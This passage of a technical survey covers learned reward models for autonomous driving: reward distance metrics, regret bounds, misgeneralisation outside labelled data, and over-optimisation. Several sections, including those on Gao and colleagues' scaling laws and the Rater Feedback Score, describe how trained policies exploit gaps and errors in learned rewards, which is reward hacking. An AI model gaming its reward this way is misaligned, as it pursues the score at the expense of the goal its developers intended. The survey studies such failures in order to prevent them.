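When the true reward is known, researchers can compare the two functions directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards that differ only in scale or potential-based shaping have the same best policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove these differences first. Their distance, EPIC, replaces each reward with a standard version:

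$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first term in the brackets cancels γΦ(s′), the second cancels −Φ(s), and the third removes the constants that remain. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

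Gleave and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze, where a moving point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. All the training labels came from the known true reward. They also designed a reward called Mirage, which is correct everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one, measured on two sets of transitions, and the true return of a policy trained on that reward.

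| Reward | Distance, expert's transitions | Distance, expert's and random transitions | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preference pairs | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

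Mirage looks perfect on the expert's transitions because the expert never goes near the false goal, but a policy trained on Mirage does very badly. Adding random movement to the test data exposes the problem.

The AIRL rows matter for any pipeline that trains a new policy on a saved reward. The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed. In this maze, the learned rewards were useful only near the behaviour they had been trained on.

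Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC because it does not bound the worst-case loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Their own distances also account for how the environment responds to actions, and they prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. In small random environments, one of these distances correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The STARC distance is harder to estimate in continuous environments. For two equivalent rewards in a robot-arm task, the estimate was 0.90 instead of 0, which the researchers attribute to sampling noise.

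These distances are hard to apply to driving because they need a true reward to compare with. A network that copies PDMS has one, although PDMS scores whole plans rather than single transitions. There is no formula for an expert's sense of good driving, so a network that learns it has no true reward to be compared with. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human labels, but the result then depends on the stand-in's accuracy. Computation is another limit, since *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact EPIC values are feasible only in small environments.

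### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

Mirage is an example of a general problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low *regret*, which is the true reward a policy loses by optimising the learned reward instead.

For example, suppose that in the slip-road scene, one in a thousand plans in the training distribution drives along the hard shoulder. An expert would score these plans 0, but the reward model scores them 1. It scores every other plan correctly, and the best of those gets 0.9.

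The model's average error is 0.001, and it ranks 99.8 percent of random pairs of plans correctly. But a policy that maximises the model's reward drives along the hard shoulder every time and loses 0.9 in true reward. A test set of 1,000 random plans has a 37 percent chance of including none that use the hard shoulder, so it could miss this error.

The average error weights each mistake by how common the plan is in the data, but optimisation searches for the highest-scoring plan, however rare it is. If the average error is ε, the error on a plan with probability p can be as large as ε/p.

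Regret can be bounded if every plan has at least probability p in the data. It is then at most the error on the truly best plan plus the error on the chosen one, which sum to at most ε/p, where ε is the average error. With ten equally common plans and an average error of 0.01, regret is at most 0.1. If the rarest plan has probability 0.001, the same bound requires an average error of at most 0.0001. With continuous steering, any exact trajectory has probability zero, so a bound needs a further assumption, such as that rewards change smoothly between similar trajectories.

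Gleave and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure for full rollouts:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here R is the true reward and ‖R‖₂ measures its size. K measures how poorly the test data cover the transitions that the optimal policies for the two rewards make. If either policy makes some transition a thousand times as often as it appears in the data, K is at least 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying the distance is then at least 1.6 million times ‖R‖₂, so the bound is informative only if the distance is tiny.

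Adding more samples from the same distribution therefore improves the test set only slowly. Deliberately adding rare plans is more useful, especially ones that an optimised policy might choose.

### Testing the policy trained on the reward

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and evaluate how the policy drives, but this takes a lot of compute and the result can be ambiguous. Gleave and colleagues point out that the policy may drive badly because the reinforcement learning failed, even if the reward is good. The test may also fail to expose a mistake in the reward, which makes a bad reward look good.

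Suppose an expert ranks merging behind a lorry first, hanging back second and squeezing in last, but the reward model swaps the last two. The policy still picks the right merge while the gap behind the lorry is open. If a van closes that gap, the policy squeezes in instead of hanging back.

Research on language models also shows that accuracy on pairs is no substitute for this test. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, at almost any level of accuracy, one reward model can improve a policy much more slowly than another because its scores vary less across the policy's outputs. For example, scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 rank four merges in the same order as 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, but they produce a much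 smaller gradient in plain policy gradient training. GRPO should reduce this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

The trained policy also needs an independent evaluation, which the PDMS formula can't provide if the reward model was trained to reproduce it. Blind comparisons by human annotators, as in the evaluation of TrajHF, would show whether people think the driving improved.

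## How learned rewards behave outside the labelled data

A test set shows how accurate a reward model is on trajectories like those in the set. In use, the model also has to score different kinds of trajectories, because the car may drive in a new place, rare events happen, and reinforcement learning changes how the policy drives.

### New places and rare events

There is little evidence on how well learned rewards work in a new city, where junctions, signs and driving habits differ, or in a new car, which often has different cameras. DriveReward stayed useful when moved from real scenes to a simulator. A racing reward also worked on a second track, though only a single weight had to transfer.

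Driving policies perform badly outside their training data. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 published planners on a recorded drive through the centre of a city that was new to them. The best of them reached 0.78 on a rule-based score, compared with 0.91 for the human driver and 0.88 for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. Nine produced plans that would hit the stopped vehicle ahead in at least half of the frames where the car was waiting in a queue. The change of camera contributed to the poor results. Altering the images to look as if they came from one planner's original camera raised that planner's score from 0.62 to 0.69, with no further training. A reward model that scores trajectories from camera images is probably also sensitive to a change of camera.

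Rare events are a problem even in a familiar city. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes how they affect world models, networks that predict what the cameras will see after a given action. Driving data contain many dangerous situations that ended safely and almost none that ended in a crash. A world model trained on these data tends to predict that dangerous situations will end safely, so a reckless plan can look as safe as a careful one. One remedy is to add real accident videos to the training data.

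This optimism varies between models. *MiraBench* (2026) tested three video models on robot tasks, changing each task so that the robot's action should fail. The models showed the action succeeding in 60, 38 and 0 percent of clips, with about 30 clips per model.

### Why training takes the policy out of the labelled data

Reinforcement learning is meant to change how a car drives, even when the developer keeps the car in one city. Developers usually collect the labels before this training, and the labels cover only recorded drives and the plans of an early policy.

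The exact solution for training with a KL penalty shows roughly how far the policy moves. It multiplies each plan's reference probability by exp(R/β), where R is the plan's predicted reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the distance that the reference policy's plans cover in four seconds is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the predicted reward rises by 0.02 per extra metre, the optimised policy's distances have the same standard deviation, but their mean is 0.02 × 5²/β = 0.5/β metres higher.

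| β | New average distance | Reference plans that go at least this far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 m | 16% |
| 0.05 | 110 m | 2.3% |
| 0.02 | 125 m | about 1 in 3.5 million |

Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the reference policy whether the learned reward is right or wrong. If driving faster is better in a given scene, the policy should shift toward faster plans. But if the labelled plans come from the reference policy, the reward model soon has to score kinds of plans for which it has few or no labels.

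### What a reward model learns where it has no labels

The training loss measures errors only on labelled trajectories, so two reward functions that agree on all of those have the same loss even if they differ elsewhere. The network's architecture and the details of training determine its scores outside the labelled data. Those scores can be wrong, a failure that *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robot rewards, calls "out-of-distribution misgeneralization".

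When the labelled driving is near-expert, a model is more likely to learn a reward that fits the labels but fails outside them, because the features of good driving tend to occur together. Suppose that every labelled merge approaches the gap from behind. A reward for getting closer to the gap and a reward for moving further forward then rank these merges in the same order. The rankings differ only when a car has driven past the gap, which never happens in the labelled data. A policy trained on the second reward would drive past the gap.

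Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found errors of this kind in rewards learned for simulated robots. They use the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that has low test error but produces a bad policy when reinforcement learning optimises it.

Tien and colleagues used tasks that each have a known true reward. They trained an expert policy on that reward and replaced some or all of its actions with random ones, which produced trajectories of varying quality. They then used the true reward to label every pair of trajectories, so these preferences are not human judgements. The largest dataset had 52,326 pairs. They trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and then trained a new policy on the reward model.

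| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one. The reward was therefore wrong, even if the reinforcement learning was also imperfect.

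The feeding task resembles the gap example. Most of the labelled trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the patient's head. In the arm task, fast rotation happened to correlate slightly with high reward, and the new policy spun the arm at speeds that never occurred in the labelled data.

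The reward model with the best validation score may not be the most accurate outside the labelled data. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the labelled data, with EPIC distances of 0.21 and 0.23. On the states that the new policies reached, the larger network was further from the true reward, at 0.71 compared with 0.60.

Missing inputs also caused failures. When the reward model for feeding had no information about the food, the success rate of the policy trained with it fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. DriveReward has a similar gap because it relies on the front camera.

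A simulated running robot was a partial exception. Its reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was a direct input to the reward model. With enough data, the learned reward roughly matched the true one. Few driving rewards outside racing are that simple.

### Later tests with misleading colours

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a misleading correlation into the training data in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, and a program labels the trajectory in which it does so as the better one. In each task's training data, the larger cube always has the same colour.

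When the task was to pick up a cube, a reward model trained on exact positions ranked 98.0 percent of test pairs correctly, but only 54.0 percent after the researchers swapped the colours. The accuracy of a reward model trained on camera images fell from 83.3 to 16.7 percent, so it was mostly choosing by colour. But when the task was to push the cube, the model trained on exact positions still ranked 98.7 percent of pairs correctly after the swap.

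One remedy is to add a reason to each label, here that the cube is larger. Training then encourages the reward model to predict the preference from the part of its internal representation that matches this reason. The model was also trained on a second task, in which the larger cube had the other colour. With reasons, accuracy on the swapped pick-up pairs was 82.0 percent using positions and 70.7 percent using images. Training on both tasks without reasons gave 60.0 percent using positions and 16.7 percent using images.

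Someone judging driving could similarly explain that one merge left more room for the van. But a program generated the reasons in this experiment, and they were always correct, while real explanations are sometimes vague or wrong. Collecting more comparisons without reasons brought only small improvements.

### DreamerAD and its labelled neighbourhood

In *DreamerAD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy with a world model and a learned reward. They warn that world models trained on near-expert driving can hallucinate when a trajectory is far from the human driver's. A reward computed from a false prediction is likely to be wrong too, even if the reward model handles accurate predictions well. They therefore label and explore only trajectories near the human one.

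The world model comes from Epona, a system that predicts both future video and the car's trajectory. Epona refines each frame in 100 steps, which takes about two seconds and is too slow for reinforcement learning. Yang, Zheng and colleagues trained the world model to match the result of two smaller steps in one larger step, and repeated this until a single step was enough. A frame then takes 0.03 seconds. The reward model uses the world model's internal features, so training doesn't need to turn them into images.

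The reward model's training trajectories come from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192. For each scene, only those that end within 10 metres along the road, 5 metres to the side and 20 degrees in heading of the human's endpoint are kept. These are sorted by sideways distance, and 256 are picked at equal intervals so the set includes both small and large deviations.

All the labels come from NAVSIM's rule-based simulator rather than from human judgement. For each trajectory, the simulator computes eight EPDMS sub-scores, excluding extended comfort, over the first half-second, the first second, and so on up to four seconds. This gives each trajectory 64 labels.

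The reward model makes its predictions in the same half-second steps. At each step, its input is the trajectory so far, together with the world model's features for the past and the predicted future. It predicts the eight sub-scores, which a formula then combines:

$$r_t = \log\Big(\prod_i p_i^{w_i} \times \sum_j w_j q_j\Big)$$

The p_i are the four penalties (such as collisions), the q_j are progress and the other weighted terms, and the w are weights. If the model predicts a collision score close to zero, the logarithm becomes strongly negative, and good progress can't offset it. The final reward is a weighted sum over the eight steps, so a plan that goes wrong only in its fourth second scores better than one that goes wrong immediately.

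During reinforcement learning, the policy proposes a trajectory, the algorithm samples similar ones from the vocabulary, and the reward model scores them. GRPO then updates the policy, with an imitation loss and a KL penalty to keep it close to its starting point.

| Version | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | 97.1 | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 85.1 |
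| DreamerAD | 98.0 | 97.2 | 87.8 | 97.4 | 87.7 |

The learned reward in DreamerAD made the policy safer and slightly slower, unlike the one in IRL-VLA. One reason may be how DreamerAD combines the sub-scores, since the IRL-VLA reward may have let progress offset a collision. PDMS also rose, from 86.2 to 88.7. Both results use the same family of formulas that the reward model was trained to copy, on recordings from the same dataset, so they don't test how well the reward works elsewhere.

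Replacing the step-by-step reward lowered EPDMS from 87.7 to 87.0. Two other ways of sampling trajectories gave 87.0 and 86.6. Yang, Zheng and colleagues explain that these methods produce jagged paths, which lead to more hallucination. The sampling comparison supports using smooth trajectories, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the distance limits.

They also trained the reward model on a fifth of the data, which lowered EPDMS only to 87.5, and concluded that the model generalises well. It seems to need little data for scenes like those in NAVSIM. But training on a smaller sample of the same scenes doesn't test the model in a new city or on trajectories outside the 10-metre limit.

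### How a good plan can fail when the car follows it

Zhu and colleagues found a different problem, which occurs even without errors in a reward model. They use two rule-based rewards, both consisting of EPDMS with added penalties for ignoring stop signs, pedestrians on crosswalks and people directing traffic. Each reward scores a different trajectory.

The *plan reward* scores the policy's complete plan, starting from the position and speed in the recording. A real car drives only the first half-second or so of a plan before making a new one from wherever it has ended up. The *execution reward* therefore simulates several rounds of planning and driving, and scores the path the car takes. The car's position and speed change during these rounds, but the camera images still come from the recording.

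A third version anchors the execution reward to human motion. It compares the change in speed over the first segment of the plan with the range of changes that human drivers make in similar conditions:

$$R = R_{\text{exec}} \times (0.5 + 0.5\,R_{\text{human}})$$

R_human is 1 if the plan's change of speed is no more than 1 metre per second outside the human range, and falls to 0 over the next metre per second. It is also 0 if the first segment is unsafe. A plan with an unusual change of speed can therefore lose up to half of its reward.

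Zhu and colleagues trained a published diffusion planner by imitation on part of the 51-minute drive recorded in the new city, and then applied reinforcement learning with each reward. The closed-loop test generates new camera images as the car moves.

| Training | Score of single plans | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
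| Imitation, then plan reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then execution reward | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| Imitation, then execution reward with human anchor | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

Training with the plan reward produced the plans that scored highest on that reward, but the worst driving. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues kept the camera images fixed and changed the speed they gave to the planner. After training with the plan reward, the first segment of a plan was on average 0.70 metres per second faster than the car's current speed. The offset was already 0.64 metres per second after imitation, and training with the plan reward did not remove it.

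In a single plan, an extra 0.7 metres per second for half a second moves the car forward by less than 40 centimetres, which rarely changes the score. When the researchers sped up the first segment of 300 human trajectories by one metre per second, the average score changed by less than 0.001. But the next plan starts from the higher speed and adds another 0.7 metres per second. If nothing corrected this, seven rounds of replanning would add almost 5 metres per second, and after four seconds the car would be about 10 metres too far forward, which is enough to hit the car in front in a traffic queue.

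This is the compounding error of behaviour cloning again. The plan reward only evaluates plans from states that the human driver reached, so reinforcement learning with it doesn't train the policy to recover from its own mistakes. The execution reward does train recovery, and its anchored version reduced the speed offset to nearly zero (−0.07). A reward model that copied the plan score perfectly would share its weakness. DreamerAD's step-by-step scores have the same weakness, because all eight describe a single plan from the recorded starting point.

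Scoring the execution accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The human anchor added only 0.8 percentage points, or about two successes in 270 test runs, but it kept the scores of single plans from falling below the level they reached after imitation training.

The 90 test events last only four seconds each, and in half of them the published planner's plans had failed. The other road users replay their recorded movements. The problem may also depend on the data. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, with different test events, the plan reward raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3 to 89.6 percent. Success was 90.9 percent with the anchored execution reward.

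### Lowering the score where reward models disagree

One way to make a reward more cautious is to train several reward models and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

$$R_{\text{cautious}} = \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n) - \lambda\,\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)$$

The models start from different random weights or train on different parts of the data. They should give similar scores where there are many labels, but may not elsewhere. The constant λ controls the size of the penalty. The table shows a hypothetical ensemble of four models with λ = 1.

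| Plan | Four scores | Mean | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Strange plan, models disagree | 1.00, 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Strange plan, models share an error | 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The penalty corrects the ranking in the second row but not in the third. Models are especially likely to share an error when a misleading correlation holds throughout the data. For example, if every labelled merge approaches the gap from behind, so does every merge in any subset.

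The coloured cubes provide some evidence of this. The 16.7 percent accuracy is an average over three training runs. If the runs used the same test pairs, a majority vote of the three reward models would have been right on at most a quarter of the pairs, so combining the models would not have fixed the mistake.

An ensemble can in principle help with all three kinds of shift if its members disagree about the unfamiliar input. But the penalty for disagreement may also discourage an emergency swerve when it is the right thing to do, because swerves may be rare in the data.

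Related methods apply the same idea to other networks. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) controls a car with an ensemble that predicts returns, and uses the disagreement between its members to adjust a separate safety controller. A 2026 textbook with the same main title as the 2017 overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, subtracts the disagreement between models that predict the next state. Neither tests an ensemble of driving reward models, so it remains unclear how often such models share errors in practice.

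### Limiting how far the policy can stray

A developer can also keep the policy close to the labelled data, using the KL penalty, DreamerAD's neighbourhood around the human trajectory or Zhu and colleagues' human anchor. These methods limit the shift that training causes, but they help little in a new city, where even a policy that stays close to its reference policy meets unfamiliar scenes.

Small deviations can also add up. The speed offset in *Beyond the Benchmark* was less than a metre per second in any one plan, so a limit on how far each plan can deviate could easily have allowed it.

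A strict limit can exclude good driving. A car that brakes slightly harder than the human did, by a constant 1.25 metres per second squared, ends up 10 metres further back after four seconds. At normal road speeds, DreamerAD's labels therefore include no emergency stop unless the human driver also slowed down. The limit keeps the world model in situations similar to its training data, but the reward model gets no examples of these stops, which matter most in rare events.

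A KL penalty meant to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data can be unreliable if a network has to estimate it. Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish that data from the new policy's behaviour, and used its output to estimate the penalty. They tried four penalty weights, from 0.01 to 10, and none helped. The network stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, and the policy found behaviour that got a high learned reward and a low penalty. This is evidence only against that way of estimating the penalty. A KL penalty towards a reference policy uses the two policies' own probabilities, so it doesn't need such a network.

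### Labelling the policy's new behaviour

When the policy's driving differs from the labelled data, the most direct response is to label it. The policy trains for a while, judges or a simulator score its latest trajectories, and the reward model trains on the enlarged dataset before the policy resumes training. DAgger uses the same loop, but its labels are actions instead of rewards.

Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they compared ten trajectories from the latest policy with each other and with the original ones, then updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. A shortage of new labels can't be the whole explanation, because even with their largest dataset, this procedure would produce about three times as many new pairs as original ones. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and more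 rounds or larger updates might work better.

Choosing which trajectories to label may help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested this in small grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In the recordings the agent usually stops at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward calm water instead of arrival. A policy can then earn that reward by standing still anywhere.

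Their method picks the trajectory whose label should reduce the reward model's uncertainty the most, and places it in a full ranking of the trajectories chosen so far. With the same number of comparisons, it raised the average return in this task from 12.9 to 18.1. It had a higher average return than the standard method in all six tasks, but there were only five runs per task, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. A simpler version that chose individual pairs by their expected information was often no better than the standard method. The trajectories came from a fixed dataset, so the experiment doesn't test labels on a policy's new behaviour.

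New labels cover the trajectories that the policy has started to produce. They cover a new city only if the policy drives there, and rare events only if they occur during data collection. New labels can also contain the same errors as the old ones if the judge still lacks the relevant information. For example, the judge can't see how other drivers would react to the car if the traffic is replayed from a recording and can't brake for it.

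A reward model that copies a rule-based score is fairly easy to update as the policy changes, because a simulator supplies the new labels. If the labels come from an expert, policy training either pauses until the expert has labelled the latest driving or continues with a reward model that has no labels for it.

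## How a policy exploits errors in the learned reward

Optimisation makes highly scored trajectories more common, whether or not the scores are accurate. Suppose a reward model rates one merge too high and an equally common merge too low by the same amount. The two errors cancel in the model's average error, but training makes the policy produce the overrated merge more often and the underrated one less often. The errors that affect its driving are therefore mostly overestimates.

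### Selection among noisy scores

A policy can exploit errors in the learned reward even if they are only random noise. Suppose a plan's learned score is its true quality plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their standard deviations are 1 for the quality and 0.5 for the error. The car samples several plans and drives the one with the highest score.

| Plans sampled | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average true quality | Overestimate |
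|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |

All three rows use the same reward model, whose scores have a correlation of 0.89 with true quality. A test on ordinary plans would therefore give the same accuracy for each row, even though the overestimate grows with the number of plans.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for a score X̂ that consists of a true value X and normal, independent noise Z:

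$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

Here the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so a plan that scores 2 has an average true quality of 1.6.

With noise of this kind, stronger selection still improves the driving, but more slowly than it raises the score. Optimisation can make a policy worse than it was at the start only if the errors are of a different kind, for instance rare and very large.

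### A near-collision with a high score

Suppose the reference policy chooses among three trajectories: an ordinary merge, a slightly better one and a near-collision. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the near-collision a 3 instead of its true reward of 0. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(learned reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

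| | Ordinary merge | Better merge | Near-collision | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | | |
| True reward | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | | |
| Reference policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Optimised, β = 1 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Optimised, β = 0.5 | 57% | 8% | 35% | 1.71 | 0.67 |
| Optimised, β = 0.3 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 2.76 | 0.12 |

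At β = 1, the three products are 0.90 × e¹ = 2.45, 0.09 × e^1.2 = 0.30 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.20. They sum to 2.95, so the near-collision has a probability of 0.20/2.95, or about 7 percent. It becomes more likely than the ordinary merge once β falls below 2/log 90, or 0.44.

The reward model is exactly right about 99 percent of the reference policy's plans, but its one error dominates the result. The error also displaces the better merge, a real improvement, which gains one percentage point at β = 1 but has almost disappeared at β = 0.3. A developer who monitored only the learned reward would see it rise from 1.04 to 2.76 and might conclude that training was going well.

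### Over-optimisation curves for language models

In a 2022 study of language models, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

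The policy's distance from its starting point, d, is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. As d increased, the gold score rose at first and then fell, following a different formula for each method. In best-of-n sampling, one of these methods, the policy generates n answers and the reward model picks one.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
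|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | twice the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Each formula peaks where its derivative is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They note that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

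Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a policy with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues interpret the decline mainly as a failure of the reward model outside its training data, since random noise alone would not make the gold score fall. They also found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. A developer therefore can't apply one algorithm's safe KL limit to another, and has even less basis for applying a language model's limit to a car.

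*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, when GPT-4 judges quality. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't avoid overoptimization. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in quality.

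Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. For M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

M comparisons can only help to find the best of a limited number of answers, and the quality of the best answer grows very slowly with the number of candidates. This argument assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution. Once the KL divergence K is well above log M, further optimisation can't help and may do harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as many labels would justify only about twice the KL limit.

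Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, but log M explained 99.0 percent. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training policies by reinforcement learning.

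It is unclear whether anyone has measured such a curve for driving. The closest results plot quality against training time rather than KL divergence. Gen-Drive's score rose and then fell during fine-tuning, much like the language-model curves, but four checkpoints with unknown KL distances are not enough to fit α and β.

### Learned driving rewards

The evidence that driving policies exploit learned rewards is mostly indirect. Gen-Drive trained its reward model on fixed checks and GPT-4o's choices. Further training made the driving worse, and the developers suspected that the policy was exploiting the reward model. IRL-VLA trained its reward model to reproduce a rule-based score, and the policy trained on that model drove further but collided more often.

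Most of DriveReward's labels also came from formulas. It shows the effect of selection more clearly because it involved no policy training. When choosing among four trajectories, it picked faster but slightly more dangerous ones, as expected from selection if the model overrates some risky plans.

Falling test scores are consistent with exploitation, but unstable training can also cause them. The evidence would be stronger if the learned reward kept rising while human ratings of the same driving fell.

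### Gaps in a rated reward

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which comes from human ratings and a fixed formula rather than a trained network. Lu, Huang and colleagues identify two ways in which a policy could exploit it:

- RFS checks the trajectory only at three and five seconds, so the car could swerve in between at no cost.
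- RFS uses the best match among the rated trajectories, so the policy could learn to copy whichever well-rated one is easiest to match.

To close the first gap, they check the trajectory every second. To close the second, they replace the best match with a weighted sum. At each checked time, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \sum_p w_p\, y_p\, d_p, \qquad w_p = \frac{\exp(\tau y_p)}{\sum_q \exp(\tau y_q)}$$

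where y_p is the rating of trajectory p, and d_p falls from 1 towards 0 as the plan moves away from that trajectory. The weights w_p depend only on the ratings, so the policy can't change them by driving differently. The constant τ controls how strongly they favour the best-rated trajectory.

In this example, people rated three trajectories 9, 6 and 4, and the plan matches one exactly and is far from the other two. The table leaves out RFS's minimum score of 4.

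| Rating of the matched trajectory | Best match | Weighted sum, τ = 0.3 | Weighted sum, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

With the original formula, copying the middle trajectory earns two-thirds of the reward for copying the best one. With the weighted sum at τ = 0.3, it earns about a quarter of that reward, so the policy has less to gain from copying the middle trajectory.

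Lu, Huang and colleagues trained policies with different versions of the reward on 338 rated driving sequences and tested them on another 100. All results are in standard RFS, and the policy scored 7.696 before reinforcement learning.

| Training reward | Best RFS on the 100 test sequences |
|---|---|
| Original formula | 7.990 |
| Checks every second | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 8.147 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.130 |
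| Both changes, τ = 0.5 | 8.097 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |

The weighted sum seems to help, while the extra checks make almost no difference. But the test can't show whether the extra checks worked, because standard RFS still scores only the positions at three and five seconds. A policy trained on the original formula could swerve at four seconds without changing its score. Inspecting the trajectories between those times would be a better test.

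The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Each figure is the score of a run's best checkpoint, which the researchers chose using the same 100 sequences. The score first falls and then rises as τ decreases, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

They also report what they call a standard sign of reward hacking. In one run, the algorithm compared plans in a scene only if a classifier predicted that they had the same driving intention, such as turning left or slowing down. RFS kept rising on the training sequences, reaching 8.156, but on the test sequences it peaked at 7.864 and then fell, even though the training loss included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.002.

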